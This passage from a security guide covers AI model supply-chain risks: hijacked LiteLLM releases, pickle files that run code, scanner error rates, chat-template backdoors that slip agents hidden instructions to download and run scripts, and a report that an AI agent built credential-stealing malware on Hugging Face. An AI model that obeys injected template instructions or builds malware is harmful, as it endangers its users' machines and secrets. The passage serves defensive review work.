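Even after publication, the record was unreliable for automated matching. Its text correctly names Trivy 0.69.4, but the range that OSV's software extracted for Trivy covers everything before 0.35.0. A tool that relied on the range would flag years of old releases and miss the malicious one. People still had good reason to treat the case as urgent, because GitLab's advisory lists CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws among its references.

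LiteLLM, whose hijacked releases would have passed an integrity check against PyPI, used Trivy to scan its own builds. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the compromised Trivy exposed an access token, and that releases containing malware then appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, uploaded from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but an NHS alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the upload. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that people downloaded a compromised version more than 40,000 times.

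By the next morning the case had an advisory, PYSEC-2026-2, which Schaumann (2026) circulated to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. A scan could now find the bad versions, but PyPI reports that the malware ran on installation, so the passwords and keys on those machines had probably already been stolen. A match still showed an organisation which secrets to replace. Scanning only today's environment can miss affected machines, since a server may have installed 1.82.8 and upgraded the next day. LiteLLM published scripts that search old build logs for the two versions, and an organisation that keeps dated component lists can search those as well.

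Pinning exact dependency versions gave better protection than scanning. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies. A rule against installing any release less than a week old would also have kept out both malicious versions. That rule would delay the diffusers fix, though, so it needs an exception for reviewed security updates.

### Why a clean report says nothing about weights

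The retailer's chat service can get a clean report even though the scanner never checked its chat model. A vulnerability record needs a product, a set of affected versions and preferably a version with the fix, but the file `support-8b-4bit` has only a repository name and a commit. A fault in the base model could be present in this file and in all the related models, such as the support firm's original and other people's quantised copies. These have different names and hashes, and no range of version numbers would cover them all.

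The faults are also hard to put into a record. Anyone can read the code of diffusers 0.37.1 and see that the check is in the wrong place, but a language model that answers one question in fifty wrongly has no single faulty line. People can reasonably disagree about when an error rate becomes a defect, and fixing it usually means more training, which changes other answers too. Deliberate tampering would be easier to record, but somebody has to discover it first, so a scan would not have flagged PoisonGPT on the day its makers uploaded it.

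A scanner can flag CVEs in model-loading software without checking the models themselves. The diffusers records describe a fault in the library and don't identify any malicious repositories. After the upgrade, a user who sets `trust_remote_code=True` when loading from a malicious repository will still run its code.

A useful report would therefore distinguish "looked up, no record found" from "could not look up", since an empty findings column could mean either. For the chat service, transformers belongs in the first group and both models in the second.

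### Licences of packages

SCA tools usually report licences alongside vulnerabilities, starting with the licence the package declares. Newer Python packages can give a standard code from the SPDX list of licences, such as `MIT` or `Apache-2.0`. Older ones often have free text, or a category such as "BSD License" that covers several licences. More thorough tools also compare the licence files in the package with standard licence texts. If the file and the declaration conflict, a person has to read both and perhaps ask the maintainer.

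A blank licence field needs the same attention. Copyright law reserves copying to the owner by default, so software without a licence is not free to use. But the tool may have caused the blank, as GitHub's does when a version is missing. A report can also show one licence where several apply, which happens when a package under a permissive licence contains compiled copies of other libraries.

Whether a licence is a problem depends on what the organisation does with the software. The Affero General Public License (AGPL), for example, requires anyone who runs a modified version as a network service to offer its source code to the users. The retailer could use an AGPL package unmodified without this duty, but would have to offer the source code if it changed a few lines and used the modified version to run its public chat page.

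### Licences of models

The evidence for a model's licence is the licence tag in the model card, any licence file in the repository, and the terms of whatever the model came from. A tool that reads only the tag can miss many of the terms that apply, because Hugging Face allows the tag `other` for licences without a standard code and an uploader can choose any tag.

Suppose the base model of `support-8b-4bit` is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the anonymous uploader tagged the copy `apache-2.0`. The tag doesn't replace Meta's terms, because the uploader can't give away rights that belong to Meta. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the agreement and to begin the model's name with "Llama". A service that contains the model must display "Built with Llama", and everyone who uses the model must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. A reviewer can see from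 the name alone that `support-8b-4bit` breaks the naming rule. The retailer should read the base model's licence, then check whether the support firm added its own terms. This works only if the card names the right base model.

Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study such declarations at scale, in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* They found that many models had no stated licence, and that several projects may have breached the licences of the models they used.

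Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences further, through 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application had a permissive licence that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. This licence drift matters to the retailer because someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn of the restrictions. The 35.5% is not a count of legal violations, because an application's licence covers its own code. A program that only downloads a model when it starts may not need to pass on the model's terms in that licence, although the person who runs the program still has to obey them.

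The researchers also built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses as rules, and they report that it can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Such a tool could do much of the routine comparison if the declarations it reads are true. No tool can settle whether a dataset's non-commercial licence restricts the weights trained on it, because lawyers still disagree about this. If the support firm used such a dataset, the retailer needs legal advice, but it can ask for it only if somebody recorded the dataset.

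## Scanning model files before they are loaded

The retailer next has to scan the model's files, which a vulnerability lookup never opens. It has to do this before the service loads the model, because loading some formats can run code that an attacker has put in the file. OWASP considers static inspection weak evidence, and researchers have since measured how well scanners find such code. In one recent test, the scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files flagged every malicious file it could read, but also more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Attackers have also begun to use parts of a repository that the scanner doesn't examine.

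### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Python carries them out in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile that each instruction can add to or take from. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 kinds of instruction, most of which only put data on the stack or combine data already there. A file saved with PyTorch typically has these three near the start:

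```
GLOBAL       'collections OrderedDict'
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
```

`GLOBAL` is an import instruction. Python finds `OrderedDict` in the module `collections` and puts it on the stack. `EMPTY_TUPLE` adds an empty set of arguments. `REDUCE` is a call instruction. Python takes both items off the stack, calls the first with the second as its arguments, and puts back the result, an empty dictionary that later instructions fill with weights.

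The format does not restrict imports to harmless functions. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands, Python calls it like any other, and the command runs while the model is loading. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a file can't contain a new function, only refer to functions already on the machine. This limit gives little protection, because Python's built-in functions include `exec`, which runs any text as a program. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also warns about instructions that alter existing objects, because an attacker can use them to change the program that is loading the file.

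Most new projects seem to use formats other than pickle, but older pickle files probably remain in use. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin and colleagues applied almost the same threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The difference between these figures doesn't measure a fall in use, because the second leaves out every older repository. Even among the new repositories, one pickle file from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

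### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

A scanner can read the instructions in a model file without running them. It collects the names of the imported functions and compares them with a list. ModelScan, from the security firm Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted functions. PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploads, uses both kinds of list.

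A forbidden list misses any harmful function that isn't on it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that the security firm ReversingLabs found on the hub after PickleScan had failed to flag them. A permitted list instead rejects harmless functions that its makers didn't anticipate.

Some functions can't be classified as safe or dangerous by name alone. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO11, a widely used image-recognition model, needs it to reconnect one of its modules on loading, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to flag both the legitimate file and the malicious one, or pass both.

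A scanner's permitted list can matter more than the choice of scanner. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a permitted list built from 3,000 files in popular repositories. With this list, Fickling caught every malicious file in the company's test and passed 99% of the safe ones. The test was fairly easy, however, because the company's staff made the malicious files by inserting payloads into ordinary ones. When Qin and colleagues ran Fickling with its default list, which permits only a few basic Python functions, it flagged 99.5% of harmless files. Anyone who relies on a Fickling result should find out which list produced it.

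### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues built a scanner called DITTO and compared it with the other three on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files.

| Scanner | Files it could read, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling (default list) | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
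| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The two error rates cover only files that the scanner could read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe, and its 8.4% implies that it couldn't read nine others, so it failed to identify 16 of the 92. PickleScan's 0% also leaves out malicious files that it couldn't read. A library such as PyTorch often wraps pickle data in an archive, and a scanner that searches the archive differently from the library can miss what the library will load. All three older tools failed to read the same seven malicious files for this reason. The retailer should therefore treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

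DITTO avoids the problem by letting the real library open the archive and intercepting the pickle data before Python executes it. It then works through the pickle's instructions, recording each risky import or call instead of performing it. A language model reads the relevant part of this record and judges whether the calls look like a normal part of rebuilding the model. DITTO can therefore pass YOLO11's use of `getattr` and still flag a malicious use.

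DITTO's results need some caution because its developers also assembled the test. It found all 92 malicious files, but a tool that misses about 3% of such files in the long run could plausibly do the same. The results also depend on the language model. When the researchers replaced their default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstration files that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. In 7 of its 20 false alarms over three runs, the default model contradicted itself by describing harmless behaviour correctly and then returning a verdict of "likely malicious".

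PickleScan's false alarms were nearly as frequent in an earlier part of the study, where it flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how rare malicious files are. Suppose an organisation screens 10,000 pickle files, 5 of them malicious, and each scanner catches all 5. With a false-alarm rate of 25.1%, PickleScan also flags about 2,500 harmless files, so roughly one in 500 of its warnings is correct. With a rate of 0.7%, DITTO flags about 70 harmless files, so about one in 15 of its warnings is correct.

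The general rule needs three quantities: the share *p* of files that are malicious, the share *s* of those that the scanner catches, and the share *f* of harmless files that it flags. The share of warnings that are right is then

```
p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)
```

When *p* is tiny, halving *f* nearly doubles the result, while raising *s* from 90% to 100% barely changes it. At ten minutes per warning, a reviewer would need about 420 hours to check PickleScan's warnings and about 12 hours to check DITTO's. DITTO scans more slowly, but this adds less than 12 hours of computing time for all 10,000 files.

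Ohayon and colleagues also found that existing tools performed poorly. They tested 648 harmless and 79 malicious files and scored each tool by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of malicious files found. ModelScan, Fickling and two general antivirus services scored between 7% and 63%. The researchers' own classifier, which learns from how often each kind of instruction occurs in a file, scored 90%. The antivirus services are a weak baseline because they were not designed to scan model files.

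### Loaders that refuse unlisted functions

A scanner warns the user, who then decides whether to load the file. A restricted loader runs the pickle instructions but stops at any function that isn't on its permitted list. Its most common error is rejecting a harmless model.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a loader that allows only listed functions, under the setting `weights_only=True`. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed a function that this loader forbids. Users can add the function to the list, but they must judge for themselves whether it is safe. Some libraries, including the language library flair, avoid this inconvenience by turning the restriction off, so developers who rely on PyTorch's default may not have its protection.

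PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of each machine-learning library to find the functions that the library's own models need, and permits only those. It blocked all 84 malicious files in their test, but also failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models (20.2%). Qin and colleagues note that 36 of those 51 were YOLO models.

That failure rate looks much like PickleScan's false-alarm rate, but a busy developer can ignore a scanner's warning and load the model anyway. When a restricted loader refuses a file, the service doesn't start and somebody has to find out why.

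Ohayon and colleagues object that a restricted loader is more dangerous than a scanner because it opens the file, and a gap in its protection would let the attacker's code run. This is true, but a user who gets a clean scan will open the file next, often with an ordinary loader that has no protection. Since the two tools fail in different ways, the retailer has good reason to use both, running the scan first.

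### What data-only formats remove and what they leave

The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by choosing Safetensors files. A Safetensors file contains the names, shapes and values of the weights and has no instructions for importing or calling functions. Its loader also rejects any file in which the declared weights don't exactly fill the file's data section. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle copy in the same repository, so the retailer should still check which copy its program loads.

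Safetensors doesn't protect the other files in the model's folder, including the configuration file, the tokenizer, the chat template and any Python code. It also can't show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

Other formats try to store the whole model as data, including its structure. The machine-learning library Keras does this with a description in JSON, a plain-text data format. Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, does much the same. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues studied both in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) because their makers advertised them as secure. The researchers found six new flaws, three in each, and all six let a model file run an attacker's code.

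JSON can't run anything, but these loaders read it as directions for building Python objects. Some of the flaws arose because the loader checked too little of the JSON, or checked one part and acted on another. In two cases the loader silently accepted an older format without applying the advertised protection. During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 include the fixes.

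Users can miss this when a setting has a reassuring name. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models and showed them two Keras scripts that differed only in the setting `safe_mode`. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with the setting off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The shift is large, though the sample was small and came partly from social media.

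### What a "Safe" label covers

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each uploaded file and shows the most severe result as the final label. Several weeks after their six flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration file for each, with the company's permission. Three files were labelled "Unsafe". One never got a final label because a scan stayed in the queue. The other two, both Skops files, were labelled "Safe", although none of the scanners supported the Skops format.

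Two scanners reported "No issue" for the Skops files, and the other two reported "not a pickle" and "not a model". None of these counts as a warning, so even the most severe result indicated no problem. A user who sees only the final label can't tell whether a file passed inspection or whether none of the scanners could inspect it.

The same rule makes false alarms worse, since one mistaken scanner is enough to mark a file unsafe. Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer, which holds a developer's own code, were labelled "Unsafe". The mistake came from JFrog's scanner, even though Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says JFrog built it to reduce false positives.

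Qin and colleagues collected the hub's labels for 8,859 pickle files in recent popular repositories: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They read the instructions in all 21 files labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. They didn't read the files labelled "safe", so their study doesn't show how many of those labels are wrong. Another 685 pickle files had no result. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing badge can mean that a scan is running, is waiting to start or has failed.

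A reviewer should open the detailed report and record which scanners read the file. If none did, the label is not evidence that the file is safe or unsafe.

### Chat templates and the November 2026 scan

GGUF, the usual format for running quantised models locally, has no pickle instructions either. But a GGUF file normally includes the model's chat template, which runs before every reply.

A chat template is meant to mark which text came from the user and which from the model. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops, so a template can also insert extra text when a certain phrase appears. The user never sees this text in the chat window, and a filter that examines the user's message won't find it. Some software confines the template to a sandbox, which prevents it from running commands on the machine but not from adding text, because templates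 have to add text to work.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested altered chat templates on 18 models. The models performed normally until a chosen phrase appeared, then often followed an instruction hidden in the template. None of Hugging Face's automated scans flagged the altered files. However, the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face used only 3,130 distinct templates, so an organisation could realistically review the few it needs and reject the rest.

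Attackers were using the method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan by the security project Malspark of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The word "victims" in the title overstates the finding, because one person can download a file several times and loading these files did no harm by itself.

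Three of the models came from an account called timdedid. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the model controlled an agent with permission to run commands and followed the instruction. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The other account, Mir2k, combined a template with unused file space. A GGUF file records where each block of weights begins and ends, and loading programs ignore anything after the last block. In Mir2k's two files, that space contained a Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The template made the model begin each answer with a command, and the hidden program started only if the user ran that command.

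Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced those templates with malicious ones on 26 November. Someone who reviewed a template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, but a server that fetched the newest version on the 27th would have received the malicious one. The hidden program was in the files from the start, so a check for surplus data would have found it on the first day.

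ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that Hugging Face's malware scan skips files above a certain size, so it misses many language models. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day KIberblick still found a copy of one malicious file on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

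Five models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000. This is a minimum, because the scan covered only certain kinds of tampering in repositories that were online that day. Still, tampering appears rare enough that a template scanner would need a very low false-alarm rate. Malspark examined 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup, and a tool with DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would have flagged about 4,000 harmless ones.

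### A malicious repository without weights

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious repository that JFrog found two days before Malspark's scan. A new account published it on 24 November as what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, but it contained no model. Its Python files stole passwords and access keys, and two pickle files contained the same code. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the repository. In its first test, the agent ran the code on its own machine and published its own keys.

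Five hours later the account published a second repository. It had no weights, so pickle scanners had no pickle file to read, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The danger was in the configuration file, which directed the loading library to Python code in the repository. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True` would have run that code before the library looked for any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim.

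PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickle files in the first repository, but it has no effect on Python code that the user has agreed to run. The retailer should leave `trust_remote_code` off and, if a model won't work without it, have a developer read the code first. An automatic check that scans only weight files would find nothing wrong with a repository like the second one, so it should at least flag any model repository that contains no model.

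### Checking the retailer's two models

Suppose `topic-small`, the model that sorts questions, is a pickle file, and `support-8b-4bit`, the chat model, is a GGUF file. For each model, the reviewer first chooses a commit and lists every file in it, including configuration files and Python code.

For `topic-small`, the reviewer looks for a Safetensors version from the same publisher. If there isn't one, the reviewer scans the pickle file and then loads it with PyTorch's restricted loader on an isolated machine that has no network connection or stored passwords. If it loads, the reviewer can save the weights as Safetensors and give the service only that copy. If the loader blocks the file, the error message identifies the forbidden function. The reviewer may make an exception for a routine function from a well-known numerical library, but not for one that starts programs or opens network connections,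 because a question sorter doesn't need to do either.

For `support-8b-4bit`, the reviewer extracts the chat template and compares it with the one the original laboratory published. Quantisation doesn't require changing the template, so each difference needs an explanation. A difference may be innocent, since people who convert models sometimes also correct errors in the template. It is safer to ignore the embedded template and supply a reviewed one, which popular serving programs allow.

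The reviewer also compares the length of the GGUF file with the point where its last block of weights ends. A few bytes of padding are normal, but megabytes of surplus data are not. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, makes this check and can rebuild the file without the surplus. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool and advises users to read its code and run it in isolation, as they would any program from a source they don't know.

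Finally, the reviewer sets the service to load only the commit that passed. If the uploader changes anything later, the service keeps loading the old files until somebody has checked the new ones.

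## Reading a model card as evidence

After a clean scan, the retailer still doesn't know what data a model was trained on, what its maker intended it for or how it was tested. The model card is usually the only document that covers these points, and the publisher wrote it. A reviewer can check some of the card's statements against the files and others by running the model, but has to take the rest on trust.

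### What model cards were designed to do

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, were concerned about models that perform well on average but badly for particular groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. These faults were discovered only after the systems were in use. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions, and the researchers wanted a similar document for models, one or two pages long.

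"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes completed cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

Provenance takes up only a few lines under "model details", which give the developer, date, version and licence. Even these had other purposes. The developer's name was partly to help readers spot conflicts of interest, and the version was to help them match known bugs to the right release. The researchers warn that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and say that a card need not reveal proprietary techniques. The template has no field for a file hash or a base model, so a publisher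 could complete every section without answering the retailer's questions about integrity and lineage.

The template also predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, as noted in *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results.

### Hub cards, system cards and contract documents

People now use "card" for documents of quite different kinds. On Hugging Face, the card is a file called `README.md` in the model's repository. It can begin with a block of metadata, followed by ordinary text. The block for the retailer's chat model might look like this:

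```
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-firm/support-8b
datasets:
- example-firm/support-conversations
---
```

Hugging Face turns the metadata in a model card into labels and search filters but doesn't verify it. Anyone with upload rights can change the metadata at any time.

A system card is a longer document, often a PDF, in which a laboratory describes a major release and the safety tests it ran. It may cover the whole service that customers use, including filters and other models around the main one. *EvalCards* points out that readers of any document about a whole service have to separate evidence about the underlying model from properties of everything around it. If a laboratory tested a model behind a filter and the retailer downloads only the weights, the results may not apply to the weights alone. The names are also inconsistent. For example, OpenAI's Privacy Filter has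 a card on Hugging Face that links to a PDF also called a model card.

The third kind is documentation that a supplier provides under a contract. It may never be public, and it can cover topics the buyer chose, such as which base model the supplier used or whether customer data went into training. The statements are still the supplier's own, but the buyer may have a legal remedy if they are false. The EU's AI Act also requires many providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, although it exempts some open-source models. The retailer could ask the support firm for such a document, but it couldn't get anything enforceable from the anonymous uploader.

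### A current card, claim by claim

MiniCPM5-2B is a small open-weight language model from OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group. The top of its Hugging Face page shows the account name, an Apache 2.0 licence, eight datasets, links to two research papers and a row of tags. The tags look alike but have different sources. Hugging Face can derive "Safetensors" from the file list and "llama" from the configuration file, while a tag such as "on-device" is the publisher's description of what the model is good for.

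The first five rows of the table use this page. The last three apply to any card with such a section.

| Claim | What the statement establishes | What could confirm it | What an outsider can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher: OpenBMB | Someone with access to the `openbmb` account published the page | A link to the repository from OpenBMB's own website, or a signature | That nobody has hijacked the account |
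| Base model: "llama" tag | The model uses the Llama design | The configuration file for the design, a comparison of weights for descent | The full chain of earlier models |
| Training data: eight datasets | The publisher associates these datasets with the model | The datasets' own pages, for their contents and licences | That training used all of them and nothing else |
| Licence: Apache 2.0 | The terms the publisher offers | The licence file and the terms of any base model | That the publisher holds every right it grants |
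| Architecture: "2B" in the name | The model should have about two billion weights | The configuration file and the shapes of the weights | How the publisher arrived at the weights |
| Test scores | The publisher reports these results | A rerun with the same settings | That the publisher reported every test it ran |
| Limitations | The publisher admits these problems | Inputs of the kind described | That the list is complete |
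| Safety testing | The publisher reports these tests | Public safety tests, run on the downloaded files | Private tests, or the absence of hidden triggers |

The "llama" tag doesn't show whether MiniCPM5-2B descends from Meta's weights or whether Meta's licence applies to it. Many developers train their own weights from scratch in the Llama design because existing software can then load the model without changes. Determining descent requires comparing the weights themselves.

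A reviewer should also check that the linked papers, dated June 2025 and February 2026, name this model. A card can link to any paper, and these may describe an earlier model in the series.

### Checking architecture against the files

Architecture is the easiest part of a card to check. The configuration file gives the model's dimensions, and a Safetensors file begins with a list of every tensor (a block of weights) and its shape. A reviewer can read both without loading the model, then count the weights by multiplying out each tensor's shape and adding the results. The total should be close to the advertised number, such as two billion.

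Even the file size can be enough. In March 2026 a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model offered what looked like a Qwen2 language model, one of a well-known family from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the configuration file gave 24 layers and a width of 896, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each fragment of text. A common rule of thumb for models of this general type is

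```
weights in the layers ≈ 12 × layers × width²
```

The 12 comes from about four width-by-width blocks of weights in the part of a layer that relates words to one another, and the equivalent of eight more in the part that processes each word separately. The estimate here is 12 × 24 × 896², or about 231 million weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about 460 megabytes, before counting the vocabulary. The actual file was 10,240 bytes, enough for about 5,000 weights. The researcher who found it used a lower estimate of 300 megabytes, which still made the file about 30,000 times too small. It held a short program that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and people had downloaded it 108 times.

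Newer designs need more care. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has about 26 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each fragment of text (merve, 2026, *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup*). It has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so text passes through 48 layers (Rogge, 2026, *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*). A reviewer who lists the tensors should find 24 sets of layer weights, which is consistent with a claim of 48 layers because the program that runs the model repeats the middle ones. The 3 billion figure also depends on how that program selects weights, so it can't be read from the tensor shapes.

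The same model stores most of its weights in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats. At those sizes, 26 billion weights should take up roughly 13 to 26 gigabytes, plus extra space for parts stored more precisely. Some formats pack two 4-bit weights into each byte, so a script that counts each byte as one weight would undercount them. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look closer before accusing anyone.

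These checks are much better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones. Anybody can fill a file with random numbers in the right shapes, or present another developer's weights as new. If the dimensions match, the file could be the model on the card, but the reviewer still needs other evidence that it is.

### Training data

A list of datasets is much harder to confirm, because an outsider cannot read a list of training sources from the model's weights. The reviewer can still open each of the eight datasets on the MiniCPM5-2B page, see who published it, read samples and check its licence. These checks may be useful for legal reasons or for judging whether the model suits a task.

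Running a model gives a reviewer limited evidence about its training data. If the model completes a long, unusual passage word for word, the passage was very probably in that data, though it may have come from another collection containing the same text. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, since models don't memorise most of their training data. Prompting can sometimes show that a model card's list of datasets is incomplete, for instance when the model reproduces text that none of them contains, but it can't show that the list is complete.

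For the retailer's chat model, the problem occurs three times, because the laboratory, the support firm and the uploader can each describe only their own data with authority. The uploader's data is the calibration sample, which some quantisation programs use to decide which weights to store most precisely. Honest publishers seldom describe this sample in much detail. Unsloth, which publishes quantised copies of other developers' models, has a version of Inkling 2 Mini tagged "imatrix", short for importance matrix. The tag means that the quantisation used a calibration sample, but it does not describe the sample's contents.

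### Test scores

To reproduce a score on a model card, a tester needs the exact questions, the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one of the basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where developers and outside testers had both reported the same thing, developers had filled in 0.0% of these fields and outside testers 16.6%.

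A benchmark's name may also not make clear what a score refers to. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH". The testing company Artificial Analysis lists that number as the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller set of questions. It wouldn't be comparable to a rival's score on all of MATH.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so there is usually no second source to check a score against. Among the groups of results reported by several organisations, 51.9% contained differences above the researchers' threshold of 5%. This doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong or that anyone was dishonest, because organisations may choose to retest the models they doubt, and differences in prompts or settings can easily change a score. But a buyer shouldn't choose between two models on the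 basis of a three-point difference between their cards.

A card can also mislead with true scores. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about 10. If one publisher reports only the benchmarks where its model leads, the card will show that model winning every comparison, and anyone who reruns those tests will confirm the scores. Readers can't detect the selection from the card because it omits the other results.

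The best protection against selective reporting is a stated total number of benchmarks. Rogge reports that Inkling 2 Mini leads models such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B on 32 of 48 benchmarks. This is more informative than a list of 32 wins because readers can ask which the other 16 are. If those 16 include the tests closest to customer support, the retailer should care more about them than about the 32. The retailer could also run a few benchmarks that the card leaves out.

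A rerun has its own limits. If the model chooses words partly at random, two properly conducted runs of a 500-question test may differ by a point or two. If the questions were in the training data, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score.

### Limitations and safety tests

The limitations stated in a model card are more credible than most of its other claims, because publishers have little reason to invent faults in their own product. They can also be easy to test. Mitchell and colleagues give "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" as an example of a warning a card might contain, where tokens are the fragments of text a model reads. A reviewer can give such a model short texts and see how badly it performs. This warning would matter to the retailer, because customers often write only a few words.

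The reviewer can't conclude from a short list of faults that a model has few, because the publisher may not have looked for more. *Model cards for transparent, responsible reporting*, guidance from the data science software company Posit, advises authors to keep a section even when their information is incomplete and to describe what they considered. "We tested English only" is much more useful to the retailer than a missing heading, because it identifies a gap that the retailer can fill.

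Statements about safety testing are harder to use than results from public tests, which a reviewer can rerun on the downloaded weights. Laboratories do much of their safety testing in private, with testers who try to provoke harmful answers, and an outsider who sees only the summary can't judge how hard they tried. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless, and quantisation then changes the weights again, so the safety results for the original eight-billion-weight model are weak evidence about the support firm's version. If the uploader's card repeats the original laboratory's results, those results may be accurate only for the original model.

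### How complete cards are

Many publishers leave out the parts that a reviewer needs most. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) also found that limitations were poorly covered, this time in a newer sample of models with more than 100 downloads. By then Hugging Face had about 2.9 million public models.

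Researchers have tried to make cards easier to write. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared the nine-section proposal with what developers wrote and introduced DocML, a tool that guides authors through creating and updating a card. Such a tool can flag an empty section, but the developer still has to run the test needed to fill it.

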